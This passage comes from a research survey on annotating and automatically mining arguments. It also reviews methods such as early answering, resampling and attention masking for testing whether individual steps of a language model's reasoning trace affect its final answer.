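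Three annotators applied the reduced model to 340 documents in three phases. The researchers measured agreement only on the 112 documents in the last phase, after they had finalized the annotation manual. Unitized alpha was 0.48 overall, 0.60 for comments and forum posts, and 0.09 for blog posts and newspaper articles. Only 16 documents were blog posts or articles, so the exact figure for them is unreliable, but length probably contributed to the difference. The blog posts and articles in the corpus averaged about 700 words, against fewer than 200 for the comments and forum posts, and among the comments, agreement fell as length increased. Stab and Gurevych survey earlier corpora that show a similar pattern. Kappa was 0.83 for very short texts of at most five components and 0.43 for sections of scientific articles, though the tasks differed.

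Annotators had particular trouble agreeing on refutations. In comments and forum posts, alpha for refutations was 0.08. Across all the documents, when one annotator marked a passage as a refutation, another gave it the same label 13% of the time, called it a premise 19% of the time and left it unlabelled 40% of the time. Refutations are rare in this corpus, so a few cases could have produced these figures. But the same confusion could arise in the care-home trace, where "they can work elsewhere" is a refutation.

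Annotators also disagreed about how finely to divide a text. One parent wrote that they chose public schools because they cared about their children's links with the local community, and because learning to contribute to society is the best value a child can inherit. One annotator marked this reasoning as two premises, and another marked it as one long premise. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a study of French citizens' contributions to public consultations, reports an F1 between annotators' divisions of 0.71 at the looser of two matching settings and 0.41 at the stricter one. A researcher who deletes "the premise" from a passage like the parent's could be removing one reason or two, depending on whose division they use.

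These annotators did not label warrants, so their agreement figures don't show whether people would supply the same unstated rule. The closest evidence comes from *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), in which two people rated finished argument diagrams on a scale from 1 to 3. Their ratings matched 95% of the time on whether the diagrams included suitable implicit premises, 88% on undercutters, and 80% on whether premises were linked or convergent.

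These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. The average rating for linked and convergent premises was 2.85, so nearly all ratings must have been 3, and two raters giving 3s that often would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Chance explains less of the agreement on implicit premises. But the raters were judging an existing analysis and could accept alternatives to the reference diagram, so two of them could both accept a warrant that neither would have written.

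### Marking out the arguments first

Annotators using Walton's argumentation schemes have more to do, because they must name the type of each argument as well as find it. Two studies of these schemes got very different results. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) used a debate in which other annotators had already marked each inference, while *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez, 2019) used plain newspaper text.

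| | Visser and colleagues | Lindahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | First Clinton–Trump debate, 2016 | 30 Swedish editorials, 1973 |
| Starting point | 505 inferences already marked out | Unmarked text |
| Annotators | Two, trained in argument analysis | Two master's students of linguistics |
| Guidance | Descriptions of 60 schemes and a decision tree | Descriptions of 30 schemes, three practice editorials and a discussion |
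| Compared | About 50 inferences that both had labelled | 345 arguments against 195 |
| Result | Kappa of 0.723 on schemes | Overlap of 0.26 on conclusions and 0.02 on schemes |

The decision tree leads an annotator to a scheme through yes-or-no questions. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *A decision tree for annotating argumentation scheme corpora*, illustrate it with Hillary Clinton's argument that people on the terrorist watch list should not be able to buy guns, because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy one. The annotator answers that the argument does not rely on anyone's opinion or character, that it recommends an action for a reason other than the outcome, and that it compares this action directly with another. These answers lead to "practical reasoning from analogy". Using the tree, the annotators found a scheme for 97% of the 505 inferences. Only about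 50 inferences were labelled by two annotators, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on the rarer schemes.

Kappa would not have worked for the editorials. It applies when annotators label the same list of items, whereas Lindahl and colleagues' annotators each made their own list. The researchers instead doubled the number of matches and divided by the total number of arguments. Under strict matching, two conclusions count as the same if they share at least 90% of their text, and 71 did:

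2 × 71 / (345 + 195) ≈ 0.26

If only 50% of the text has to be shared, the overlap rises to 0.34. Some of the shortfall arises because the first annotator often recorded a conclusion with several premises as several arguments, while the second usually recorded it as one. Even if all 195 of the second annotator's arguments had matched, the overlap would have been only 0.72.

Nine of the 71 matching conclusions also had the same scheme. The paper reports this as 0.02 of all arguments, although its own formula gives 0.03. The share among matching conclusions, 13%, is more useful for a comparison with the debate. (The paper gives 0.25 here, apparently because the calculation doubled the matches without counting both annotators' arguments in the total.) Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so the two debate annotators must have chosen the same scheme at least 72% of the time.

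Marking out the arguments in advance cannot explain all of that gap. In 20 cases the editorial annotators agreed on the conclusion and at least one premise, so they were looking at much the same argument, but they chose the same scheme only twice. One passage stated that high unemployment was unacceptable and concluded that creating jobs was the most important task. One annotator called it an argument from consequences and the other an argument from popular practice. The decision tree and the debate annotators' experience probably helped a good deal with choices like this. Lindahl and colleagues suggest better instructions as one remedy. They knew of no study that had compared the two ways of working while holding everything else constant.

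The contrast does show how much disagreement arises before anyone chooses a scheme. Most of the arguments that each editorial annotator found were missing from the other's list, and better scheme definitions would not have changed that. For the debate, an earlier team had already located the arguments, but with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.610 on a sample of the larger collection that includes the debate). The 0.723 therefore measures how well people agree on an argument's type once someone else has located it. A researcher who starts with a raw trace has to locate the arguments as well as classify them.

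Annotators can also agree more often when the choice is simpler. When Lindahl and colleagues merged the schemes into broader groups, the number of matches among the 71 conclusions rose from nine to 17. Visser and colleagues also tried a different classification, in which annotators labelled each statement as fact, value or policy, and reached a kappa of 0.778. That distinction is useful for open questions because evidence bears on facts differently than on values. The annotators still disagreed about Donald Trump's remark that the man who set up Clinton's "illegal server" was taking the Fifth Amendment. One read it as a statement of fact and the other as a value judgment.

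### Mistakes or alternative readings

Training and a better manual should fix disagreements caused by annotators' mistakes, but forcing annotators to agree throws away information if they disagree because the text supports more than one sound analysis.

Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed (2022), in *Disagreement space in argument analysis*, studied why annotators disagree. Pairs of trained annotators independently diagrammed 67 excerpts from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, and a senior analyst classified 1,402 disagreements between their diagrams. The analyst attributed 65% to errors, which were breaches of the annotation manual such as pointing a support link in the wrong direction. The analyst attributed another 20% to vague language and 15% to real ambiguity, where the text supported two distinct analyses.

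Many of the errors, such as leaving the words "I think" in a claim, don't affect the structure of the argument. But among disagreements about how to split the text and connect the parts, errors still make up 66% and ambiguity 27%. Ambiguous connections appeared in 85% of the diagrams. In one excerpt, a speaker says that people feel forgotten, feel let down, and feel that opportunities are not what they were. One annotator split this into three statements and found a restatement and an inference. The other split it into two and found only a restatement. The researchers accept both analyses, so whether the passage contains an argument depends on where the annotator divides it.

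Lindahl (2024) emphasizes alternative readings much more in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*. Eight people marked the argumentative passages in nine threads from Swedish online forums. One marked 10% of the text and another about 60%, and word-by-word alpha was 0.30. Lindahl argues that most of the disagreements she examined were different but plausible versions of the same argument, often with different boundaries. In a related collection of political tweets, annotators often disagreed about which words expressed an attitude, but when three of them had marked the same words, they agreed 92% of the time on whether the attitude was positive or negative.

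The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an annotation counts as an error only if it breaks the manual's rules. The *Question Time* manual had detailed rules for dividing text, but Lindahl's annotators could mark a passage of any length, so a difference over boundaries could not count as a mistake. Each study also has a weakness. The *Question Time* study relies on one senior analyst's judgment, and Lindahl's uses selected examples without counting how many disagreements were of each kind.

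There is good evidence that training and clearer rules help annotators agree. After Stab and Gurevych improved their manual, their joint alpha for all components was 0.767, up from 0.72 in their previous study. In another study that Visser and colleagues describe, annotators with little training had a kappa of 0.1 on types of argument, which rose to 0.307 with more training and better guidelines. But a rule can create agreement by settling an open question arbitrarily. If a manual required annotators to treat every benefit in a trace as a separate reason, they would all label "fewer staff would be off sick" that way, even though the writer might not have meant it as a separate reason.

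Researchers who build a standard set of labels usually keep only one analysis of each text. Habernal and Gurevych took a majority vote where they could, and Stab and Gurevych settled disagreements in meetings. Scoring against such a standard penalizes a program for finding a different but sound analysis. Lindahl's alternative is to keep the different readings, either by combining them in one standard or by using each annotator's labels separately.

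Keeping both readings also helps someone who wants to edit a trace, because the readings may predict different results. In one of Lindahl's forum threads, a writer argued that a three-year-old should not have to be grateful to a parent's new partner for moving in. Three annotators marked exactly the same words but summarised them differently. One wrote that the child has nothing to be grateful for, and another that the child is too young to understand the sacrifice. If a model had written the passage, a researcher could change the child's age to fifteen, which would remove the second reason but not the first.

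## How well automatic argument mining performs

Analyzing arguments by hand is slow. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, asked annotators to find unstated premises and conclusions in tweets. The annotators worked at an estimated 7.5 tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours of the work a day excruciating. Testing many long reasoning traces therefore requires automating at least part of the analysis.

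Argument mining programs usually work in stages. On the care-home trace they would do the following:

1. Find the units, for example by splitting "Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere" into two.
2. Classify each unit, so that "the city should adopt the mandate" becomes the main claim and "vaccinated staff pass on less flu" a premise.
3. Link the units, with an arrow from each premise to whatever it supports or attacks.
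4. Supply what is unstated, such as the warrant that leads from saving lives to adopting the mandate.

Each stage takes the previous stage's output as given. Suppose the program fails to split the sentence about refusing treatment, which contains both an objection and the reply to it. It then has to give both the same label. If it chooses "premise", the linking stage may draw a support arrow from the whole sentence to the recommendation, and the last stage will write a warrant for that arrow, perhaps that a city may require treatment of workers who can find other jobs. The finished diagram then omits the objection and includes a reason for the mandate that the trace never gave.

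Errors also compound from one step to the next. A link joins two units, so a program that finds 80% of the units will find both ends of only about 64% of the links (0.8 × 0.8), if its misses are independent. If it then gets 80% of those links right, it recovers about half of all the links.

### Programs that learn the dataset

For several years the standard method was to train a small language model, such as BERT, released in 2018, on sentences that people had labelled. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether models trained this way can recognise arguments outside the dataset they learned from. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17 in which they could sort every sentence or tweet into "argument" or "no argument". The texts included student essays, Wikipedia articles, medical abstracts, company earnings calls and presidential debates.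 From each dataset they drew 1,700 items, half of them arguments. They trained BERT and three related models on one dataset at a time and tested each trained model on all 17.

The best model had an average macro F1 of 0.79 on new sentences from the dataset it had trained on. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5.

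To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation, function words and discourse markers such as "because", which removed about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". When the models were trained and tested on stripped sentences from the same dataset, the best score fell by only 0.07 on average, or 0.05 excluding a dataset whose labels depend on five marker expressions, including "so" and "if". On the student essays it fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The models therefore kept most of their performance using words about the topic, without the words that signal a step of reasoning.

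Topic words are sometimes a real clue, since a person could also guess that "increase routes people transport easily" was once a proposal. The datasets also define arguments differently. In one, comparisons between products or programming languages count as arguments, while many others are based on claims, defined in several ways. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still score lower under another. Feger and colleagues accept that both shortcuts and conflicting definitions limit the scores.

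Training on more varied data helped somewhat. Models trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one averaged between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for training on a single dataset. Transfer also worked between some similar genres. BERT trained on scientific writing about sustainable development scored 0.82 on abstracts of medical trials. None of the 17 datasets contains reasoning traces, so a program trained on essays or debates would meet a trace as one more unfamiliar genre. (Some researchers have instead trained classifiers on labelled traces.)

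### Large language models without special training

A large language model can attempt these tasks from a written description. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets into a common format and tests eleven models on them, ten that anyone can download and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 did best on the sixteen argument mining tasks, with an average macro F1 of 0.597 when the prompt included four worked examples. Llama-3.3-70b came second, at 0.527. Without examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.542 when told to think step by step, almost the same as the 0.536 it scored with only a description of the task.

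The average of 0.597 is weak evidence of how well models produce complete diagrams, because in 12 of the 16 tasks the model receives text that has already been cut out and only has to label it or decide how it relates to another piece of text. The other four require the model to find the units in a whole document. Ajjour and colleagues examined one of these more closely, using the web discussions that Habernal and Gurevych had annotated. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 with no training on the task. Mistral-22b scored 0.270, the best result of any model, after training on other discussions from the same collection. When the researchers trained models only on the benchmark's other tasks, the best score was 0.207.

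Human annotators agreed only moderately on these web texts, so no program could be expected to score close to 1. The scoring was also strict, since a unit counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' unit exactly.

### A system that builds the whole diagram

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* describes a program that analyzes an argument through a series of prompts to a language model. The model first lists the parts of the argument, then picks out the main conclusion. Next it identifies which of the remaining parts support or attack that conclusion, and the program repeats this step for each premise found. The program never reuses a part it has already placed, so the resulting diagram can't contain circular arguments. Optional prompts separate linked from convergent premises, add implicit premises and identify undercutters. The researchers ran the program with GPT-4.1, GPT-5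 and GPT-5-mini, but they do not identify which model produced the reported scores.

The program's first test used 42 arguments from a textbook, which were on average about 50% longer than the care-home trace. One annotator compared the results with the textbook's own diagrams and ignored small differences in wording. The program identified 92.5% of the main conclusions. It failed when it merged the conclusion with a premise or when the argument left the conclusion unstated. It scored an F1 of 0.757 for finding units, losing points partly because it often merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart. It got 80.6% of links right, but this figure excludes arguments in which fewer than two units matched.

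The two people who rated the finished diagrams gave the program's handling of undercutters an average of 2.90 out of 3. That average overstates how well the program handled them, because only eight arguments included undercutters and an argument that needs none gets a 3. If the other 34 arguments all received a 3, the average for those eight was about 2.5.

The researchers then ran a simpler version of the program on Stab and Gurevych's student essays and on abstracts of medical trials. They compared it with an argument-mining system that Morio and colleagues trained in 2022. The table gives F1 scores, including the program's scores when the researchers gave it the annotators' units.

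| Text and task | Program alone | Program given correct units | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: find units | 0.330 | – | 0.852 |
| Essays: classify units | 0.227 | 0.626 | 0.757 |
| Essays: link units | 0.004 | 0.229 | 0.557 |
| Abstracts: find units | 0.597 | – | 0.709 |
| Abstracts: classify units | 0.276 | 0.619 | 0.648 |
| Abstracts: link units | 0.208 | 0.515 | 0.397 |

Errors in finding units carry over into the scores for links. If the errors were independent, the link score would be roughly the score for finding units squared, times the linking score for correct units, because each link has two ends. On the abstracts, this gives 0.597 × 0.597 × 0.515 ≈ 0.18, close to the actual 0.208. On the essays, it gives about 0.025, but the program scored only 0.004, so its errors lowered the score more than independent errors would. One possible reason is that the program works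 down from the main conclusion, so a mistake near the top of a long essay's diagram can misdirect the search for everything below it.

The diagrams also varied considerably from run to run, though the researchers give no figures for this. They suggest generating several diagrams and choosing the most coherent. Because of this variation, diagrams of a trace made before and after an edit might differ even if the edit didn't change the argument.

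### Whether exact matching is to blame

The researchers attribute much of the poor performance to the scoring. If a program includes an extra "therefore" in a unit, exact matching counts two errors, one for missing the correct unit and one for adding a wrong one, even though the extra word wouldn't matter to anyone editing a trace.

They tested this explanation by rescoring the units according to how much text they shared with the annotators' units. With a threshold of 0.6 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, F1 for the essays was about 0.82, close to the trained system's 0.852 under exact matching. At a threshold of 0.8 it was still above 0.60. The program therefore located most of the material. (The same analysis puts the essay score near zero when only exact matches count, which conflicts with the 0.330 in the main results. The researchers do not explain the difference.)

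With a loose threshold, two units can also count as a match despite differences that would spoil an experiment. Suppose the annotators mark "Staff may refuse treatment" as a unit, and the program marks the whole sentence, "Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere". The units have 26 and 55 characters. One common measure of similarity divides twice the shared characters by the total in both units, which gives 52/81, or 0.64, so the two would count as a match. But deleting the shorter unit removes an objection and leaves its reply, while deleting the longer one removes both.

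Boundary errors cannot explain all the linking errors either. Given the correct units, the program still scored 0.229 for links in the essays, less than half the score of the trained system, which had to find its own units. On the abstracts, the program scored 0.515 and the trained system 0.397, but only the program had been given the units. Some of the remaining gap on the essays may exist because the trained system learned the annotators' conventions, such as allowing each premise only one target, from its training examples. Feger and colleagues' results would suggest this.

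Another test of the explanation is a task that doesn't require finding boundaries. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* by Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave models complete texts and asked them only to classify each one. In one collection of sentences about eight controversies, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, the choices were "for", "against" and "no argument". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, averaged over four versions of the prompt. On arguments from debate websites, where the only choices were "for" and "against", it agreed 91.9% of the time. So even without boundaries to find, the model disagreed with the annotators on more than a fifth of the sentences when it also had to decide whether there was an argument.

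Some of those disagreements came from errors in the original labels. The researchers had one annotator relabel 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had differed from those labels. The annotator judged the model wrong on 355 and right on the other 87. Counting those 87 as correct would raise the model's accuracy on the topic from about 78% to 82%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody rechecked the sentences on which the model and the labels agreed.

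GPT-5.2 and two other leading models in the study most often had difficulty with sentences that draw a contrast, using words such as "but" or "although". One speaker strongly supported the right to bear arms but wanted something done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b classified this as no argument, apparently because it gave too much weight to the first half. The care-home sentence about refusing treatment has the same form, and a trace in which a model weighs reasons on both sides will contain many like it.

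Classifying single texts was fairly repeatable. The researchers ran the same texts three times through the models they could host on their own computers, and for models larger than eight billion parameters, agreement between runs (kappa) was typically above 0.8. They did not run this check on GPT-5.2. A diagram has more chances to vary because it involves many more decisions than a single label.

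GPT-5.2, from late 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies, but its scores are for classification only. The results for complete diagrams come from GPT-5 or earlier models, and newer ones may well do better. Pietroń and colleagues' results suggest that size alone does not determine performance, because gpt-oss-120b scored 82.1% on the eight controversies and GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when each model's final answer was chosen by a vote among its answers to the four prompts.

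### Supplying the unstated warrant

Finding a missing warrant is harder to score, because the text doesn't contain the correct answer. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by offering two possible warrants to choose from. Each of its 1,970 items gives a reason, a claim and the two warrants. One warrant lets the reason support the claim, and the other would make the same reason support the opposite claim. The task became a public competition in 2018.

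An item about the care-home trace might give "vaccinated staff pass on less flu" as the reason and "the city should adopt the mandate" as the claim. The warrants could be "a mandate would leave the homes with more vaccinated staff" and "a mandate would not leave the homes with more vaccinated staff".

In 2019, Niven and Kao reported that BERT reached 77% on this task, three points below the average for untrained people. They showed that the score came from word cues. The word "not", for example, appeared more often in the correct warrant than in the wrong one, so a model could do well without relating the warrant to the reason. To remove the cues, they paired each item with a copy that had the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. In the care-home item, the copy would claim that the city should *not* adopt the mandate. Each warrant was now right once and wrong once, so its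 wording alone no longer indicated the answer, and accuracy fell to about chance.

More recent models do well on the original items. In Ajjour and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70b had a macro F1 of 0.908 when given four examples. Four examples are too few to teach a model a weak statistical cue, so this is better evidence of understanding than BERT's score was. But the items have been public for years, and the model may have been trained on them. Its score fell to 0.549 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Formatting may explain some of the drop, because the model sometimes didn't follow the instructions for presenting its answer under that prompt.

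Choosing a warrant is also much easier than writing one. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed premises and conclusions from annotated arguments and asked models to choose the missing part from five options. GPT-4o's average F1 was about 0.54 for arguments that run in a chain and 0.50 for linked premises, compared with about 0.2 for random choice. When GPT-4o had to write the missing part itself for 95 items, its F1 was only 0.258, even though the two expert judges accepted any answer that fitted the context, including those that differed from the original. In most of the failures, the model had copied or combined statements already in the argument.

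This test is also easier to score than a real search for warrants, because the original authors had written down every missing part. When an author leaves something out, people may not agree on what it was, or on whether anything is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators had an alpha of 0.516 on whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated part. A small model trained on their labels reached a macro F1 of 0.676 on 149 new tweets, and it did not have to identify what was missing. Pastor and Oostdijk also list an earlier study in which annotators wrote the premises needed to connect pairs of claims from online debates. On average, two annotators' versions shared 32% of their words, which may understate their agreement because people can express the same idea in different words.

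A program can also add redundant premises. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* includes an argument that thieves avoided a long corridor. The reason given is that the guard there, a serious and well-trained professional, saw nothing. The program added five implicit premises. Two are almost identical, and each combines the ideas that such a guard would stay awake and would notice intruders. Two more state those ideas separately. If a researcher denied only one of the four, its content would remain in the others.

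Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, used formal logic to check premises written by a language model. They gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim from a collection of short argumentative texts, told it whether the premise supported or attacked the claim, and asked it to write the missing steps. Software translated all the sentences into logical formulas and treated similar phrases, such as "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving", as equivalent. A solver then checked whether the premises guaranteed the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

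Without the added steps, this procedure identified the correct relation for 42.6% of 420 pairs, while random guessing would be correct for a third. One added premise raised the figure to about 51%, and four raised it to 55.5%. Because the model was given the relation in advance, the result does not show that it could have identified the relation itself. Longer additions also give the software more phrases to match, which could explain some of the improvement regardless of their content. Feng and Hunter did not test this by adding irrelevant sentences.

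One example argues from "landfills also produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash". When asked for a single missing premise, DeepSeek v3.2 wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for six steps, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health. The two versions attribute different arguments to the same author. If tests showed that the gases were harmless, the longer argument would fail, but the shorter one would hold because the landfill would still smell.

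## Changing one step of a trace and measuring the effect

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the model's answer depended on a particular premise or conclusion in its trace, however the trace is divided. For example, they could use several methods to test whether "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" affected the recommendation in the care-home trace. These methods differ in what they change and what they hold fixed.

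| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The trace stops after a chosen sentence | The question and the trace up to that point | Whether the answer matches the original |
| Inserted mistake | One sentence becomes false, and the model rewrites everything after it | The question and the trace before that sentence | Whether the answer matches the original |
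| Resampling | The model writes a new sentence and everything after it | The question and the trace before that sentence | The change in the distribution of answers |
| Attention masking | Later text can no longer draw on the sentence | Every word of the trace | The change in the model's predictions for later words |
| Removal from a fixed trace | One unit disappears | Every other word, before and after | The change in the probability of each later unit |
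| Predicate replacement | A term in the question becomes an invented word, and the model writes a new trace | The rest of the question | Whether the conclusion of each step changes |

An experiment that changes a step but keeps the later text fixed measures only the step's direct effect on what follows. Letting the model rewrite the later text also captures indirect effects, such as when a premise leads the model to generate another reason.

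### Early answering and inserted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed tests that much later work uses or criticises. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged only four sentences.

In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If a model recommends the vaccine mandate before it has any of the care-home trace, and still does after each sentence, the trace made no difference to its answer. They call reasoning post hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. Their score is 0 if every shortened trace leads to the same answer as the full one, and it rises as more answers depend on later sentences.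 The score was 0.44 on algebra word problems, where the trace changed more than 60% of the answers, and 0.02 on easy school science questions, where it changed fewer than 10%.

To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model multiplied 30% by 20% and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The question still contained the right figure, so the model had relied on the trace. On this test, algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07. Some edits may have had no effect because they were not real mistakes, though the researchers estimate that at least 80% were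 plausible ones.

The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order, but that order was only weakly related to how much the trace improved accuracy. Questions from a Chinese civil-service logic exam had the second-highest score on both tests, although writing a trace raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point. A trace can therefore change answers without improving accuracy. The researchers also replaced whole traces with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and reworded them, which left accuracy about the same. This suggests that, for that model, the benefit came from the trace's content and not from its length or exact wording.

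Newer models often repair inserted mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. The edits ranged from paraphrases and random characters to false mathematical facts. The model then continued each edited trace eight times. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer on nearly every problem. Models often recovered after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and accuracy fell when a paraphrase made such phrases rarer. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen a trace by more than 200%.

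An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the inserted sentence or that it corrected the mistake. A longer continuation, or one that disputes the sentence, suggests a correction. For example, if a researcher inserted into the care-home trace the claim that vaccinated staff pass on as much flu as other staff, the model might counter it with other evidence and still recommend the mandate. The answer would stay the same even though the claim had affected the model's reasoning.

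### Resampling a sentence

Early answering can also give credit to the wrong step. Suppose a model decides early in a trace to check whether refusing staff could find other work, and establishes much later that they could. If the model has to answer right after the decision to check, the decision will seem to have no effect. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they do the following:

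1. Keep the trace up to the point just before S, and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence T and ends with an answer A′.
2. Keep the trace up to and including S, and let the model continue another 100 times. Call these answers A.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S (written T ≉ S).
4. Compare the two distributions of answers using KL divergence.

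They call the result counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Suppose the model recommends the mandate in 90 of 100 runs that contain "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu". When it resamples from just before that sentence, it writes something equivalent in 60 runs and something different in 40. If it recommends the mandate in 30 of those 40, or 75%, the sentence has an importance of

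0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.09

Without step 3, the comparison would include the 60 equivalent runs, which would dilute the measured effect. If 90% of them also ended in the mandate, the overall rate would be 84% and the importance only about 0.02.

This procedure is an experiment, even though the model chooses the replacement sentences. The model generates each new sentence using only the text so far, so if two runs differ only in their latest sentence, any systematic difference in their answers comes from that sentence.

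Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When they measured the effect by early answering instead, calculations had the largest effect. The results probably differ because a calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but the model would often have done the same calculation anyway.

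In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, which is wrong because the first digit's binary form starts with a zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, had been falling for several sentences but rose sharply after this one. Early answering missed the rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

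The thirteenth sentence states a decision to do a calculation and gives no reason to believe that the answer is 19, so a diagram of the argument would probably leave it out. The sentence can have a high importance score without supporting the conclusion, because the score measures how much the answers change when the model writes this sentence instead of something else it might have written.

The scores also depend on the test for whether two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues converted sentences into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. Their cutoff was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different by definition. Such measures often give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. "Vaccinated staff pass on as much flu" could therefore count as equivalent to the original premise,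 even though it is the most important alternative for the argument. The estimate is also unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements count as different.

Noise is also a problem in long traces. With 100 runs on each side and answers split about evenly, chance alone often produces differences of up to 14 percentage points. If a researcher tested all 144 sentences of a typical trace at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would appear to matter even if none did. Du and colleagues reduce this risk by treating the estimates along a trace as one series and looking for jumps that last.

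### When no single step matters

Resampling can also miss a reason when the trace contains other reasons for the same answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or altered one step of a trace at a time. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach the correct answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps.

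Some of those other steps may repeat the one that was changed, and others may support the answer independently, like convergent premises. To find convergent premises, a researcher has to change two or more steps at once, which takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so resampling every pair 100 times would take about a million continuations. A researcher could use an argument diagram to pick out the few pairs that seem to support the same conclusion, and resample only those.

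Du and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. They estimated the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from each point in a trace. For a small model, this chance was above 50% from the first step onwards in 61% of responses with its reasoning mode on, and in 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to respond. But every run from the first step still included the rest of the reasoning. The model could produce the same figure if it needed that reasoning and could reliably reach the answer by several routes. Early answering could help separate these explanations, because a model that had already solved the problem should answer correctly without a trace, while one that needed to reason should often fail.

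### Leaving the rest of the trace in place

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next word. Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct links between sentences by blocking all attention from later text to one sentence. The words of the trace stay the same, but the model has to process the later ones without using that sentence. The researchers then measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

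Bogdan and colleagues compared the masking results with a version of resampling that measures how much one sentence raises the chance that another will appear. In one trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 32 percentage points the chance of a later sentence about going through each step again. The two methods' results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. Even so, the methods would often disagree about whether one particular sentence led to another. Masking also creates conditions that were absent from the model's training, which could itself change the model's predictions.

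Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove the text itself. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the trace at blank lines and the question into sentences or lines. It deletes one unit at a time, leaves everything else in place and records how probable the model finds each later unit. The measure is the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). The researchers then fit a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on those before it. For a later unit *t*, the equation is

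average log probability of *t* ≈ *c* + *b*₁*I*₁ + *b*₂*I*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*I*ₙ

Each *I* is 1 if an earlier unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and each *b* is that unit's importance for *t*. The default version makes one deletion per unit, so *b* is the drop in log probability when that unit is deleted. If deleting "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" lowered the average log probability of "So a mandate would save lives" from −0.5 to −0.7, the deleted sentence's importance would be 0.2. Each token of the later sentence would be about 18% less likely on average.

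The effect on the final recommendation might be close to zero, because "So a mandate would save lives" is still in the trace and supports it. AttriCoT can help follow an argument link by link, but a low score for the last link doesn't show that the premise was irrelevant to the answer.

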